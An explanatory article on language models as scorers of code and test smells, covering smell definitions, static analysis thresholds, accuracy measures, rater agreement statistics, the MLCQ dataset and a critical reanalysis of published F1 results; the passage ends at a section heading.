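# Language models as scorers of code and test quality: code smells, test smells and how reliable the scores are

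## What code smells and test smells are, and how a language model scores them

A code smell is a sign in the structure of working code that the code will be hard to understand or change. A common example is a method several hundred lines long, which may always return the right answer and still take a newcomer a day to follow. A test smell is a similar sign of poor design in a test, which is code that checks other code. Programmers look for smells by reading code, and for about two decades they have also used automatic tools. Researchers and developers now also use large language models (LLMs) for this, which are programs that generate text in reply to a written request. The model receives a piece of code and returns a label, a grade or a comparison. A model used this way is an LLM scorer, often called an "LLM judge" in the literature.

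### Where the two notions come from

Kent Beck coined the term "code smell", and the 1999 book *Refactoring* made it popular (Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). Refactoring means improving the internal structure of code without changing what the code does. Martin Fowler, the book's main author, could easily explain how to refactor a program but found it hard to explain when, so he and Beck wrote a chapter describing suspicious structures, which they called smells. They deliberately gave no precise criteria, because in their experience "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". Readers had to develop their own sense of how many lines in a method are too many, so anyone who builds an automatic scorer has to choose a cut-off themselves.

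Fowler, quoted by Bergmann, defines a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the ...". "Usually" leaves room for code that has the symptom but is fine as it stands. A failing test can prove that a bug exists, but running the program cannot settle whether code has a smell, because that is a judgement about future work on the code.

Two years later, van Deursen, Moonen and colleagues (2001) extended the idea to tests in *Refactoring Test Code*. They described a Java project with about two lines of test code for every three lines of production code. They noticed that they had cleaned up the tests less thoroughly than the production code, and that the tests had problems of their own. They named eleven test smells and gave a remedy for each. The catalogue has since grown. Tran, bin Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A proposal and assessment of an improved heuristic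 for the Eager Test*, cite one review that lists 139 test smells and another that covers 22 detection tools.

### Ten smells, with two examples

Most research on smells uses Java, and following it takes only a few Java terms. A class combines fields, which hold data, with methods, which are named blocks of code that work on that data. A subclass inherits fields and methods from a parent class. Getters and setters are small methods that only read or write one field. A unit test runs a small piece of the program and contains assertions, which are statements that make the test fail if an actual result differs from the expected one.

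| Smell | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long Method | A method that is too long or does too many jobs |
| Large Class (also Blob or God Class) | A class with too many responsibilities or a very large amount of code |
| Data Class | A class made up of fields, getters and setters, with hardly any behaviour |
| Feature Envy | A method that uses the members of other classes more than those of its own |
| Refused Bequest | A subclass that overrides or leaves unused most of what it inherits |
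| Shotgun Surgery | A piece of code where one change forces many small changes elsewhere |
| Long Parameter List | A method that needs too many input values |
| Assertion Roulette | A test with several assertions and no messages to explain a failure |
| Magic Number Test | A test that contains bare numbers whose meaning nobody has explained |
| Eager Test | A test that checks several methods of the object under test |

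The code smells in the table follow the definitions in *Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM scorers on Java projects. The test smells Assertion Roulette and Eager Test come from van Deursen and colleagues. Magic Number Test is a later addition, and its definition here follows its entry in the Test Smell Catalog.

The following method, invented for illustration, has Feature Envy:

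```java
class InvoicePrinter {
    double amountDue(Order order) {
        double sum = order.getUnitPrice() * order.getQuantity();
        if (order.hasVoucher()) {
            sum = sum - order.getVoucherValue();
        }
        return sum + order.getShippingCost();
    }
}
```

The method calls five methods of `Order` and uses nothing from `InvoicePrinter`. It works, but a programmer who changes how vouchers behave will look in `Order` and may miss this calculation. The usual fix is to move the method into `Order`.

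An equally small test shows Assertion Roulette:

```java
@Test
void newAccountHasDefaults() {
    Account account = new Account("Ada");
    assertEquals("Ada", account.getOwner());
    assertEquals(0, account.getBalance());
    assertEquals(30, account.getNoticeDays());
    assertEquals("EUR", account.getCurrency());
}
```

None of the four assertions has a message, so if one fails, the programmer has to go back to the source to find out which expectation was wrong and the reason for it. Van Deursen and colleagues recommend filling in the optional message that the Java test framework JUnit accepts with each assertion. The unexplained 30 is also a magic number, and some tools would flag the whole test as eager.

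### How a static analysis tool flags a smell

A static analysis tool flags smells by fixed rules, without running the code. It splits the source text into classes, methods and statements, computes metrics from them, and compares each metric with a threshold. By default, PMD, a widely used tool, reports any parameter list with ten or more parameters. Its default threshold for method length is 60 statements, not counting comments or blank lines. Users can change both settings.

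Detecting some smells requires several metrics. PMD reports a class as a God Class only if its methods have high total complexity, it uses a lot of other classes' data, and its own methods have little data in common. The rule comes from Michele Lanza and Radu Marinescu's 2006 textbook, *Object-Oriented Metrics in Practice*, which researchers now also use as a source of wording for LLM prompts.

Rules of this sort produce the same alert for the same code every time, and a developer can look up why. In *Analyzing Dependency Distribution Changes Arising from Code Smell Interactions* (2025), the researchers wrote a detector with published metrics and thresholds, then judged every alert in a random sample correct. They counted an alert as correct if the code met the definition they had programmed, which doesn't show whether a developer would call the code a problem. Souza and colleagues cite earlier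 studies in which tools agreed poorly with developers.

One reason is the threshold at which a tool reports a smell. In *Investigating Severity Thresholds for Test Smells*, Spadini, Schvarcbacher and colleagues (2020) tried a tool called tsDetect with four developers at a software consultancy. The tool labelled a test "eager" if it made more than one call to production code. The developers objected that almost every test makes at least two such calls, and that the alerts didn't distinguish a test with two calls from one with ten.

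Spadini and colleagues then derived new thresholds from 1,489 open-source projects. They ordered the test methods by each metric, gave longer methods more weight, and set the thresholds for medium, high and very high severity at the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles. For Eager Test, these thresholds were 4, 7 and 39 calls. When applied to the same tests, the new thresholds reduced the share of test classes with an Eager Test from 26.6% to 12.9%, and the share with Assertion Roulette from 50.9% to 30.9%.

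A percentile measures how unusual a test is among other tests, which is only loosely related to how much trouble it causes. When 31 developers rated alerts from their own projects, their ratings matched the computed severity only weakly for Eager Test and Assertion Roulette, with a rank correlation of about 0.35 (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was much higher for overlong tests (0.68) and tests with branching logic (0.75).

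The other reason is loose wording. An Eager Test "checks" several methods, but the definition leaves open whether calling a method counts as checking it. The account test above calls four getters, so it is eager under a rule of "more than one call". Tran and colleagues describe another rule, from Panichella and colleagues, under which a test is eager only if it has at least two assertions and at least one of them concerns something other than the result of a getter. The account test is not eager under that rule. When Tran and colleagues applied a range of published rules to 300 Java tests by hand, the results differed greatly from rule to rule.

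### Why people want a language model to do it

Careful human review would avoid many of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of LLM scorers in software engineering, cites a survey in which 84% of researchers in the field agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, specialist knowledge and money it takes.

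Tools cost little to run, but each covers only the languages and smells it was built for. Spadini and colleagues restricted their work to Java because most of the better validated test smell tools supported only that language, and Souza and colleagues chose Java for a similar reason. An LLM accepts code in almost any language, and adding a new smell takes only a paragraph describing it. This makes an LLM easy to try, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are any good.

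The amount of code that LLMs write adds to the demand for automated scoring. In *On the Diffusion of Test Smells in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 20,505 test suites, more than any team would read by hand. The suites came from four models that are now old, and Assertion Roulette and Magic Number Test appeared in them regularly.

Interest in LLM scorers has grown fast. The review by He and colleagues covered 16 studies, and a later version, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), covered 42. The original 16 mostly dealt with whether generated code is correct or a summary is good, so smells are a fairly small part of the field.

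### From a piece of code to a verdict

He and colleagues describe an LLM scorer as a function. With their symbols replaced by words, it reads:

evaluate(type, criteria, item, reference) → (result, explanation, feedback)

The type is whether the model judges one item, compares two or ranks several. The criteria are what the model looks for, and the item is the code itself. The reference, such as a known good solution, is optional, and many scorers don't use one. The explanation and suggestions for improvement are also optional.

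In practice someone has to turn all this into text. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for LLM scorers on coding tasks, gives a formula in which the programming task, the response under judgement and the instruction are simply joined into one prompt. Only wording and layout separate the instruction from the code. A small prompt for the invoice example could look like this:

```
Feature Envy: a method that uses the members of other classes
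more than those of its own class.

Judge only the method amountDue in this class:
{source code of InvoicePrinter}

1. Which classes does the method draw on, and how often?
2. Would the method fit better in one of those classes?

Work through both questions. Then end with one line,
either "VERDICT: yes" or "VERDICT: no".
```

The first decision is how much code to give the model. Souza and colleagues included the surrounding class even when the smell concerned a single method. For some smells, one class is not enough. Judging Refused Bequest also requires the parent class, because the subclass's code does not show everything it inherits, and the evidence for Shotgun Surgery is in other files.

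The LLM next receives a definition or rubric. Souza and colleagues wrote four questions for each smell, mostly from the Lanza and Marinescu textbook. For Large Class, three questions covered the textbook's symptoms: the class centralises too much of the system's logic, its parts have little to do with one another, and it uses many attributes of other classes. The fourth, broader question came from the general description of the smell. These criteria are close to those in PMD's God Class rule, but PMD computes each quantity and compares it with a set number, while the LLM works from a description in words and nobody can see what cut-off, if any, it applies.

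The instruction then states the task and the form of the answer, and the model generates its reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Reasoning can therefore affect a score only if it comes before the score. Many prompts call for the reasoning first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, which Souza and colleagues used. The template for scoring a single answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses this order. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that build business software, has its scorer give the score first and a brief explanation second. That explanation comes too late to affect the score, though any reasoning the model did before its visible reply still could.

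A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's output is. SaaSBench uses 0, the least random setting. Souza and colleagues used 1.0 for all four of their models because one of them allowed no other value.

Last, an ordinary script extracts the verdict from the reply. In SaaSBench, the reply should be a small structured record. The script strips stray formatting, reads the score, and moves any score outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If it cannot read the reply, or the model is unavailable, it leaves the item out of both the points earned and the points possible. This is neutral as long as unreadable replies are equally common for good and bad items. If long, tangled code produced more of them, the items most likely to score badly would be left out more often and the total would be too high.

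### Labels, grades, ratings and comparisons

LLM scorers return verdicts in several forms, and the form limits what anyone can compute afterwards.

The simplest score is a yes/no label, which can be compared directly with the output of most static analysis tools because they also give yes/no answers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reprints a prompt that asks the model to answer yes or no to whether a software requirement has a given quality, and to explain its decision.

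Severity grades use an ordered scale, such as none, minor, major and critical. They give more information than a label and suit a team that wants to fix the worst cases first. The steps between grades may not be equal, so an average of grades is hard to interpret.

Rating scales score a quality such as readability, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The rating usually describes the code as a whole, not one named smell. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a reader who sees a 6 cannot tell which quality lowered it. Converting ratings into labels requires a cut-off, and moving it by one point can substantially change the number of items labelled smelly.

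In a pairwise choice, the model is given two versions of the code and picks the better one or reports a tie. This suits questions such as whether a refactoring improved a method. It cannot supply a smell rate, because both versions or neither may be smelly.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To measure a scorer that gives yes/no labels, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. Suppose a scorer judges 100 methods, of which 20 have Feature Envy according to the reference labels:

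| | Smelly by reference label | Clean by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the scorer | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Left unflagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are smelly, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of smelly items that the scorer flags, 16 of 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of clean items that it leaves alone, 72 of 80, or 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

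F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 does not count the 72 clean methods that the scorer correctly left unflagged. It also depends on prevalence, the share of smelly items in the sample. If the scorer kept its recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 on a sample where half the methods were smelly, its precision would be 0.89 and its F1 0.84. If only one method in twenty were smelly, precision would fall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.43, because false alarms from the many clean methods would outnumber the correct detections.

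A scorer with no skill can still get a high F1 score. If it flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, so on a sample where 80% of the items are smelly, its F1 is 0.89. Its specificity, however, is zero. An F1 score reported without the prevalence or the specificity is therefore weak evidence of whether a scorer can tell smelly code from clean. All of these measures are calculated as if the reference labels were correct, so a scorer that gets an item right is marked wrong if the label is wrong.

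## Where the reference labels come from and how far people agree on them

A reference label can come from people who read the code, from a static analysis tool, or from an example that someone wrote to show the smell. Researchers can conclude different things from a good score depending on which source they used.

Human ratings show whether a scorer agrees with the raters, so it matters who the raters were. *Detecting code smells using industry-relevant data* (Madeyski and Lewowski, 2023) reports that students labelled the most popular code smell datasets. Madeyski and Lewowski argue that people learn to recognise smells in industrial work and not at university, though they know of no study that properly compares students with developers.

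Comparing a scorer's labels with a tool's output tests whether the scorer reproduces the tool's rule, which is useful to a team that wants to apply the same rule in a programming language the tool does not support. The comparison does not show whether a developer would want the flagged code changed.

Textbook and injected examples have a smell because somebody put it there. For example, deleting the messages from a well-documented test with four assertions produces a definite case of Assertion Roulette. If a scorer misses many such cases, it cannot apply the definition. Catching them is weaker evidence that it can, because these examples tend to be short and clear. The invoice method above uses five methods of another class and nothing from its own, while most real methods use some of each. Published examples may also be in a model's training data, and Ouédraogo and colleagues warn that models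 can appear to do well on benchmarks that overlap with that data. Injection also guarantees labels only for the smelly half of a dataset, so someone must still check that the unaltered code is clean.

### Circular results from tool labels

Suppose PMD labels a set of methods for Long Parameter List with its default threshold of ten. A method with nine parameters is then labeled "clean". If an LLM flags that method, perhaps because four of the nine parameters always occur together and belong in one object, the flag counts as a false positive. If the researchers add "ten or more parameters" to the prompt, the LLM can reach an F1 of 1 by counting parameters. PMD already does that, and the LLM can never score higher than PMD on these labels because PMD produced them.

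When a detection tool supplies the reference labels, its mistakes become part of them. *Test smells 20 years later* (Panichella, Panichella and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with Sensitive Equality, a test smell in which an assertion compares an object's text form, so that a changed comma can make the test fail. Two detectors looked for a call to Java's `toString` method inside the assertion. Tests from the generator EvoSuite often store the text in a variable before comparing it, so both detectors found only a third of the cases in EvoSuite's tests. If either detector's output were used as reference labels, an LLM that recognised the other two thirds would have those correct answers counted as false positives, which would lower its measured precision.

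Labels produced by a tool depend on which tool is used. Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues, in *Analysing Agreement among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*, ran five tools on 12,587 Java classes from 24 open-source projects. The commercial tool Together flagged 159 classes as God Classes, DÉCOR 321, PMD 559, iPlasma 564 and JDeodorant 1,235. All five tools flagged the same 24 classes, while 1,418 classes were flagged by exactly one tool. An LLM that reproduced JDeodorant's labels perfectly would have an F1 of 1 against them, but its precision against Together's labels could not exceed 13%. Pecorelli, Di Nucci and colleagues (2019), in *On the role of data balancing for Machine Learning-based Code Smell Detection*, also list low agreement between detectors and dependence on thresholds among the weaknesses of metric-based detection.

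### How accurate the test smell detectors are

Panichella and colleagues checked two test smell detectors against labels they assigned by hand. One was an older tool that many earlier studies had relied on, and the other was tsDetect with the thresholds that Spadini and colleagues had derived. The labelled material included 49 test suites written by developers, each made up of the tests for one class. A suite counted as smelly if any test in it had the smell.

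| Smell | Tool | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion Roulette | Older tool | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Assertion Roulette | tsDetect | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Eager Test | Older tool | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Eager Test | tsDetect | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Sensitive Equality | Older tool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Sensitive Equality | tsDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Resource Optimism | Both tools | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

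Resource Optimism means that a test assumes an outside resource, such as a file, is available. Resource Optimism and Sensitive Equality each occurred in only five suites, so the figures in those rows are rough.

For Assertion Roulette, the older tool flagged about three quarters of the smelly suites and about three quarters of the clean ones. Its precision of 0.62 is no better than chance, because 30 of the 49 suites (61%) had the smell. One table in the article puts that share at 82%, but the published precision and error rates fit only the lower figure. For Eager Test, 39 of the 49 suites were smelly. Flagging every suite would have given an F1 of 0.89, while the older tool reached 0.75 and tsDetect 0.55. The older tool's developers had reported 88% precision and 100% recall.

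The same detectors performed very differently on generated tests. On 100 suites from EvoSuite, the older tool reported Assertion Roulette in 76%, whereas the researchers found it in 17%. Many of the false alarms were for tests with a single assertion, which by definition cannot have the smell. On suites from another generator, JTExpert, the same tool had an F1 of 0.97. JTExpert tends to write either no assertions or a great many, so few of its tests come near a threshold. A detector's accuracy figure therefore applies to the kind of test it was measured on.

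Two earlier studies had used the older tool's warnings as their gold standard and concluded that smells were widespread in generated tests. Panichella and colleagues found no smells in about half of the EvoSuite suites. Part of the difference is due to their giving EvoSuite more time to shorten its tests. The extra time doesn't explain the gap between 76% and 17%, because both figures describe the same suites.

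A correct label can still describe a harmless test. Panichella and colleagues also found that in 35 of the 39 eager suites, the assertions in each developer-written test belonged to a single scenario. Of the 30 suites with Assertion Roulette, 20 used JUnit 4, which identifies the failed assertion, so the missing messages caused developers little trouble. These were researchers' judgements about other people's tests, and the maintainers might have disagreed. But in the study by Spadini and colleagues, the developers who objected to tsDetect's alerts did so for much the same reasons.

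Many published smell rates depend on such detectors. Ouédraogo and colleagues took theirs from tsDetect and a second tool, JNose, partly because of doubts raised by Panichella and colleagues. Running two tools can expose a programming error in one of them, but if both follow the same rule, their agreement doesn't show that the rule is sensible. Pontillo, Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning-based test smell detection*, still described the performance of test smell detectors as limited and dependent on adjustable thresholds.

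### MLCQ, a dataset with ratings by developers

MLCQ is a collection of Java classes and methods that professional developers rated for four code smells. Between March and September 2019, 26 developers wrote 14,739 reviews of 4,770 code samples (Lewowski and Madeyski, 2020, *An online appendix for the paper "MLCQ"*). The samples came from 523 projects (Madeyski and Lewowski, 2021, *MLCQ*).

All the reviewers had worked in industry, and those with more than five years of experience wrote 67% of the reviews. They came from at least eight companies, but eight developers from a single company wrote about 55% of the reviews, so the labels lean towards the habits of that company. (Another Java dataset draws on 76 raters.)

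Each review grades the severity of one smell in one sample as none, minor, major or critical. Reviewers had no guidelines for choosing a grade and relied on their own expertise, so two reviewers may grade the same smell differently.

| Smell | None | Minor | Major | Critical | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 3,045 | 535 | 312 | 127 | 4,019 |
| Data Class | 2,964 | 510 | 401 | 146 | 4,021 |
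| Long Method | 2,556 | 454 | 274 | 78 | 3,362 |
| Feature Envy | 2,883 | 288 | 142 | 24 | 3,337 |

About 22% of the reviews gave a grade above "none", but the share of smelly samples is probably lower. The table counts reviews rather than samples, and the last 5,115 reviews were cross-checks only of samples that somebody had already graded above "none".

In the cross-check, a second developer graded the sample without seeing the first grade, but knew that it was a cross-check. If the two grades differed, the sample was reviewed a third time. Madeyski and Lewowski then used the median grade, or the higher grade if an even number of reviews left no clear middle.

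This procedure can correct the first reviewer's false alarms but not the smells that reviewer misses. If the first reviewer gives "minor" and the next two give "none", the median is "none" and the false alarm disappears. If the first reviewer misses a smell and gives "none", the sample never enters the cross-check and keeps the label "clean". A scorer that finds the smell is then counted as raising a false alarm. Nobody can tell from the dataset how often this happens, because the samples that the first reviewer passed had no second review.

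Some of the developers' ratings, especially those for Long Method, can be predicted fairly well from code metrics such as size and complexity. Madeyski and Lewowski trained conventional machine learning models on code metrics and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The best models had a median of 0.81 for Long Method, 0.57 for Data Class, 0.51 for Blob and 0.31 for Feature Envy. The low score for Feature Envy may be partly because the models had few positive examples to learn from.

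### Kappa, alpha and the effect of prevalence

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of items they label the same way. This share can be high by chance alone. If each rater labels a random 90% of methods as clean, they will agree on about 82% of all methods.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

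A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Researchers often describe the values with the Landis and Koch scale, on which agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

In this example, two raters label the same two samples of 100 methods each as smelly or clean. In both samples, they agree on 90 methods, and each rater flags five that the other does not. Each rater flags 50 methods in the first sample below but only ten in the second, where smells are rarer.

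| | Smells common | Smells rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the method | 45 | 5 |
| Only rater A flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the first sample, the chance that both raters flag a method at random is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that neither does is also 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second sample, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The raters disagree on ten methods in both samples, but their agreement is "substantial" in the first and only "moderate" in the second.

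The lower kappa partly reflects a real difference, because one rater's flag predicts the other's much less reliably when smells are rare. Rater B confirms 45 of rater A's 50 flags when smells are common, but only 5 of A's 10 when they are rare. We still need to know how common a smell is in each dataset before comparing their kappas. In MLCQ, for example, only 20 of 2,414 methods have a median grade of major or critical for Feature Envy.

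Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups. Neither, in its basic form, takes account of the size of a disagreement, so "none" against "minor" counts as much as "none" against "critical". Krippendorff's alpha can. It also handles any number of raters and copes with missing ratings, which suits a dataset like MLCQ, where some samples have one review and others three. Its formula starts from disagreement:

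alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference. Suppose two people rate four classes from 1 (no smell) to 5 (severe smell), and their pairs of ratings are 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 2 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 9, which average 2.5. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over all possible pairs of the eight ratings, which is 5.57. Alpha is 1 − 2.5 / 5.57 = 0.55. Without the last class, it would be 0.94.

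### How far developers agree on smells

Alkharabsheh and colleagues showed five classes from the search library Apache Lucene to 92 people and asked which had a God Class or Feature Envy problem. Fleiss' kappa was −0.005 for God Class and 0.013 for Feature Envy, so agreement was close to chance. Experience made little difference, as kappa for God Class was still only 0.03 among people with more than five years of it. The highest kappa for any region was 0.18, for God Class among the 23 Europeans. About a fifth of the respondents had no experience with smells, but leaving them out raised kappa for God Class only to 0.019. With so few classes, the exact values could change with another selection.

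The five tools in the same article agreed with each other more than the people did, with a kappa of 0.20 for God Class, though the tools were run on thousands of classes and the people judged five. PMD and iPlasma flagged almost the same number of classes and had a kappa of 0.37 with each other.

Hozano, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Are you smelling it?*, studied how similarly developers detect code smells, and Lima, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Do you see any problem?*, did the same for test smells. In the second study, 18 developers and 7 data scientists looked at test code that researchers had already classified as smelly and said whether they saw any issue that called for refactoring. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.21 and 0.28 for two of the ten smells and below 0.10 for most of the others.

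Those kappas are hard to interpret. The 25 participants worked in groups of five and judged 50 snippets between them, so the 25 answers for one smell seem to concern five different snippets. The article's table also contains 250 answers, while its abstract mentions more than 1,250. A simple count of the "yes" answers in the table is more useful. The participants were shown tests that researchers considered smelly, but they saw a problem in only 129 of the 250 answers, about half. They answered "yes" 17 times out of 25 for Assertion Roulette and 10 times out of 25 for Mystery Guest, a test that depends on an outside file or database.

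Lima and colleagues gave no definitions because they wanted the participants' own views. Participants who explained their answers in the same way agreed more. For Exception Handling, those who used the most common reasoning had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the whole group. Participants with similar experience did not consistently agree more.

Agreement looks much better when people apply the same written rules. In the study by Panichella and colleagues, two researchers labelled each suite using a list of rules, and they generally disagreed on 10% to 20% of cases before discussion. Only ten cases had to go to the whole team. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) describes another check, by Li and colleagues, in which two people reviewed problems reported by static analysis tools. They agreed on 91% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of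 0.82.

A kappa of 0.82 is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, although Paul and colleagues cite this result as confirmation that human agreement on code smells is low. Agreement of 91% with a kappa of 0.82 implies a chance agreement of 50%, as in the balanced sample above. If both reviewers had confirmed only one alert in ten, the same 91% would have given a kappa of 0.50. The reviewers' task was also easier than finding smells, because the tool had already identified a specific problem and Li and colleagues had excluded structural smells.

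High agreement of this kind shows that a rule is clear enough for two people to apply the same way. Both may apply it correctly and still consider the result unimportant, as happened with most of the eager suites.

### How a dispute becomes a firm label

Most accuracy measures need one label per item, so researchers merge the ratings. The class that one person rated 2 (almost nothing wrong) and the other rated 5 (a severe smell) averages 3.5. If everything above 3 counts as smelly, the class is labelled "smelly", just as it would be if both had rated it 5. A scorer that calls it clean is then marked wrong, although one of the two people would have agreed.

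The rule for merging ratings affects the label as much as the ratings themselves. With a cut-off of 4, the same class is clean. If a third person rates it 2, the average is 3 and the median is 2, so it is clean under either cut-off. If the third person rates it 4, the median is 4 and the average is 3.67, so a cut-off of "4 or higher" makes it smelly by the median but clean by the average. Adding raters reduces the influence of any one person, but if opinion is evenly split, the label still depends on who took part.

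Madeyski and Lewowski tried two cut-offs on MLCQ. The first treated every sample with a median grade above "none" as smelly, and the second treated "minor" samples as clean. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested LLMs on a subset of 1,495 MLCQ samples, of which 148 are graded minor, 95 major and 40 critical. In this subset, 18.9% of samples are smelly if minor smells count and 9.0% if they do not, so moving the cut-off by one grade removes more than half of the smelly samples.

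Disputed items also limit how well any scorer can do. Suppose people disagree on 20 of 100 items. A scorer that labels the other 80 correctly and matches the merged label on half of the disputed ones is 90% accurate, and all ten of its errors are on disputed items. A matched human baseline, which measures how well one person agrees with the merged label of the others, shows how much of this shortfall a person would also have.

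When reviews are merged into one label, readers cannot tell which samples the reviewers disagreed on. MLCQ's published file lists every review separately with a reviewer number, so researchers can report a scorer's results separately for samples on which several reviewers agreed and samples on which they disagreed.

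## How well language models detect code smells

Early results with ChatGPT were weak. In 2024, Silva and colleagues asked it to find Blob, Data Class, Feature Envy and Long Method smells in Java code. Its F1 was 0.52 for smells graded critical and 0.43 for those graded minor. Naming the four smells in the prompt, instead of asking about smells in general, made the odds of a correct answer 2.54 times higher. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date.

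Later studies report F1 scores of 0.8 or 0.9 for some smells, probably in part because the models are newer. But in several of these studies most of the items had smells, so a detector could score well by flagging nearly everything.

### Nine smells in 30 Java projects

Souza and colleagues compared four LLMs with four static analysis tools on 30 popular Java projects. They randomly drew one candidate for each of nine smells in each project and removed two duplicates, leaving 268. The candidates came from an earlier dataset the team had built from the output of static analysis tools. A smell that no tool reports therefore had little chance of entering the sample, and the clean candidates were probably code that at least one tool had flagged.

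The reference labels came from 76 final-year computer science students, who are described as developers in the paper's abstract. After a one-hour lecture on smells, nearly all of them rated ten candidates each, on a scale from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). At least two students rated each candidate, and the 157 of 268 candidates (59%) with a mean rating above 3 counted as smelly.

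The four models were GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion, and a 32-billion version of DeepSeek-R1. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so newer models may score higher. Each model had to work through the prompt's questions before reaching a conclusion, but also had to start its reply with "YES" or "NO". DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini reason before they write a visible reply. Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder do not, so any reasoning they wrote came after the verdict and could not affect it.

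Two of the nine smells have not come up so far. A method has Intensive Coupling if it interacts heavily with one or a few other classes, and Dispersed Coupling if it depends on many other classes but only a little on each. The table below gives the F1 scores. The "better tool" is whichever of the two static analysis tools used for that smell had the higher F1.

| Smell | Smelly / all | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Better tool | Flag everything |
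|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | 17 / 29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | 20 / 30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Intensive Coupling | 19 / 30 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Long Method | 25 / 30 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Dispersed Coupling | 18 / 30 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Feature Envy | 16 / 29 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
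| Long Parameter List | 16 / 30 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 16 / 30 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | 10 / 30 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The F1 of 0.73 used here for the tool JSpIRIT on Large Class is calculated from the paper's precision and recall, because the F1 of 0.63 printed in the paper doesn't match them.

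The last column is not in the paper. It shows the F1 of a detector that flags every candidate without looking at the code. If G of N candidates are smelly, its score is

F1 = 2G / (N + G)

For Long Method, the baseline F1 is 2 × 25 / (30 + 25) = 0.91, higher than the F1 of every LLM and every tool. Souza and colleagues conclude that LLMs perform strongly on Data Class, Large Class and Long Method. Against this baseline, all four models do well on Data Class, and Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder do well on Large Class. DeepSeek-R1 is slightly above the baseline on Intensive Coupling, and Qwen2.5-Coder matches it. No model beats the baseline on the other six smells. The best score on Feature Envy, Llama-3.3's 0.71, equals the baseline.

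A detector can have some skill even if its F1 is below this baseline. When 25 of 30 methods are smelly, missing a few of them lowers F1 more than flagging all five clean ones. To tell whether a detector has skill or just flags most items, we need to know how many clean items it left unflagged. We can calculate this from the published figures once we correct them.

### A likely mix-up of precision and recall

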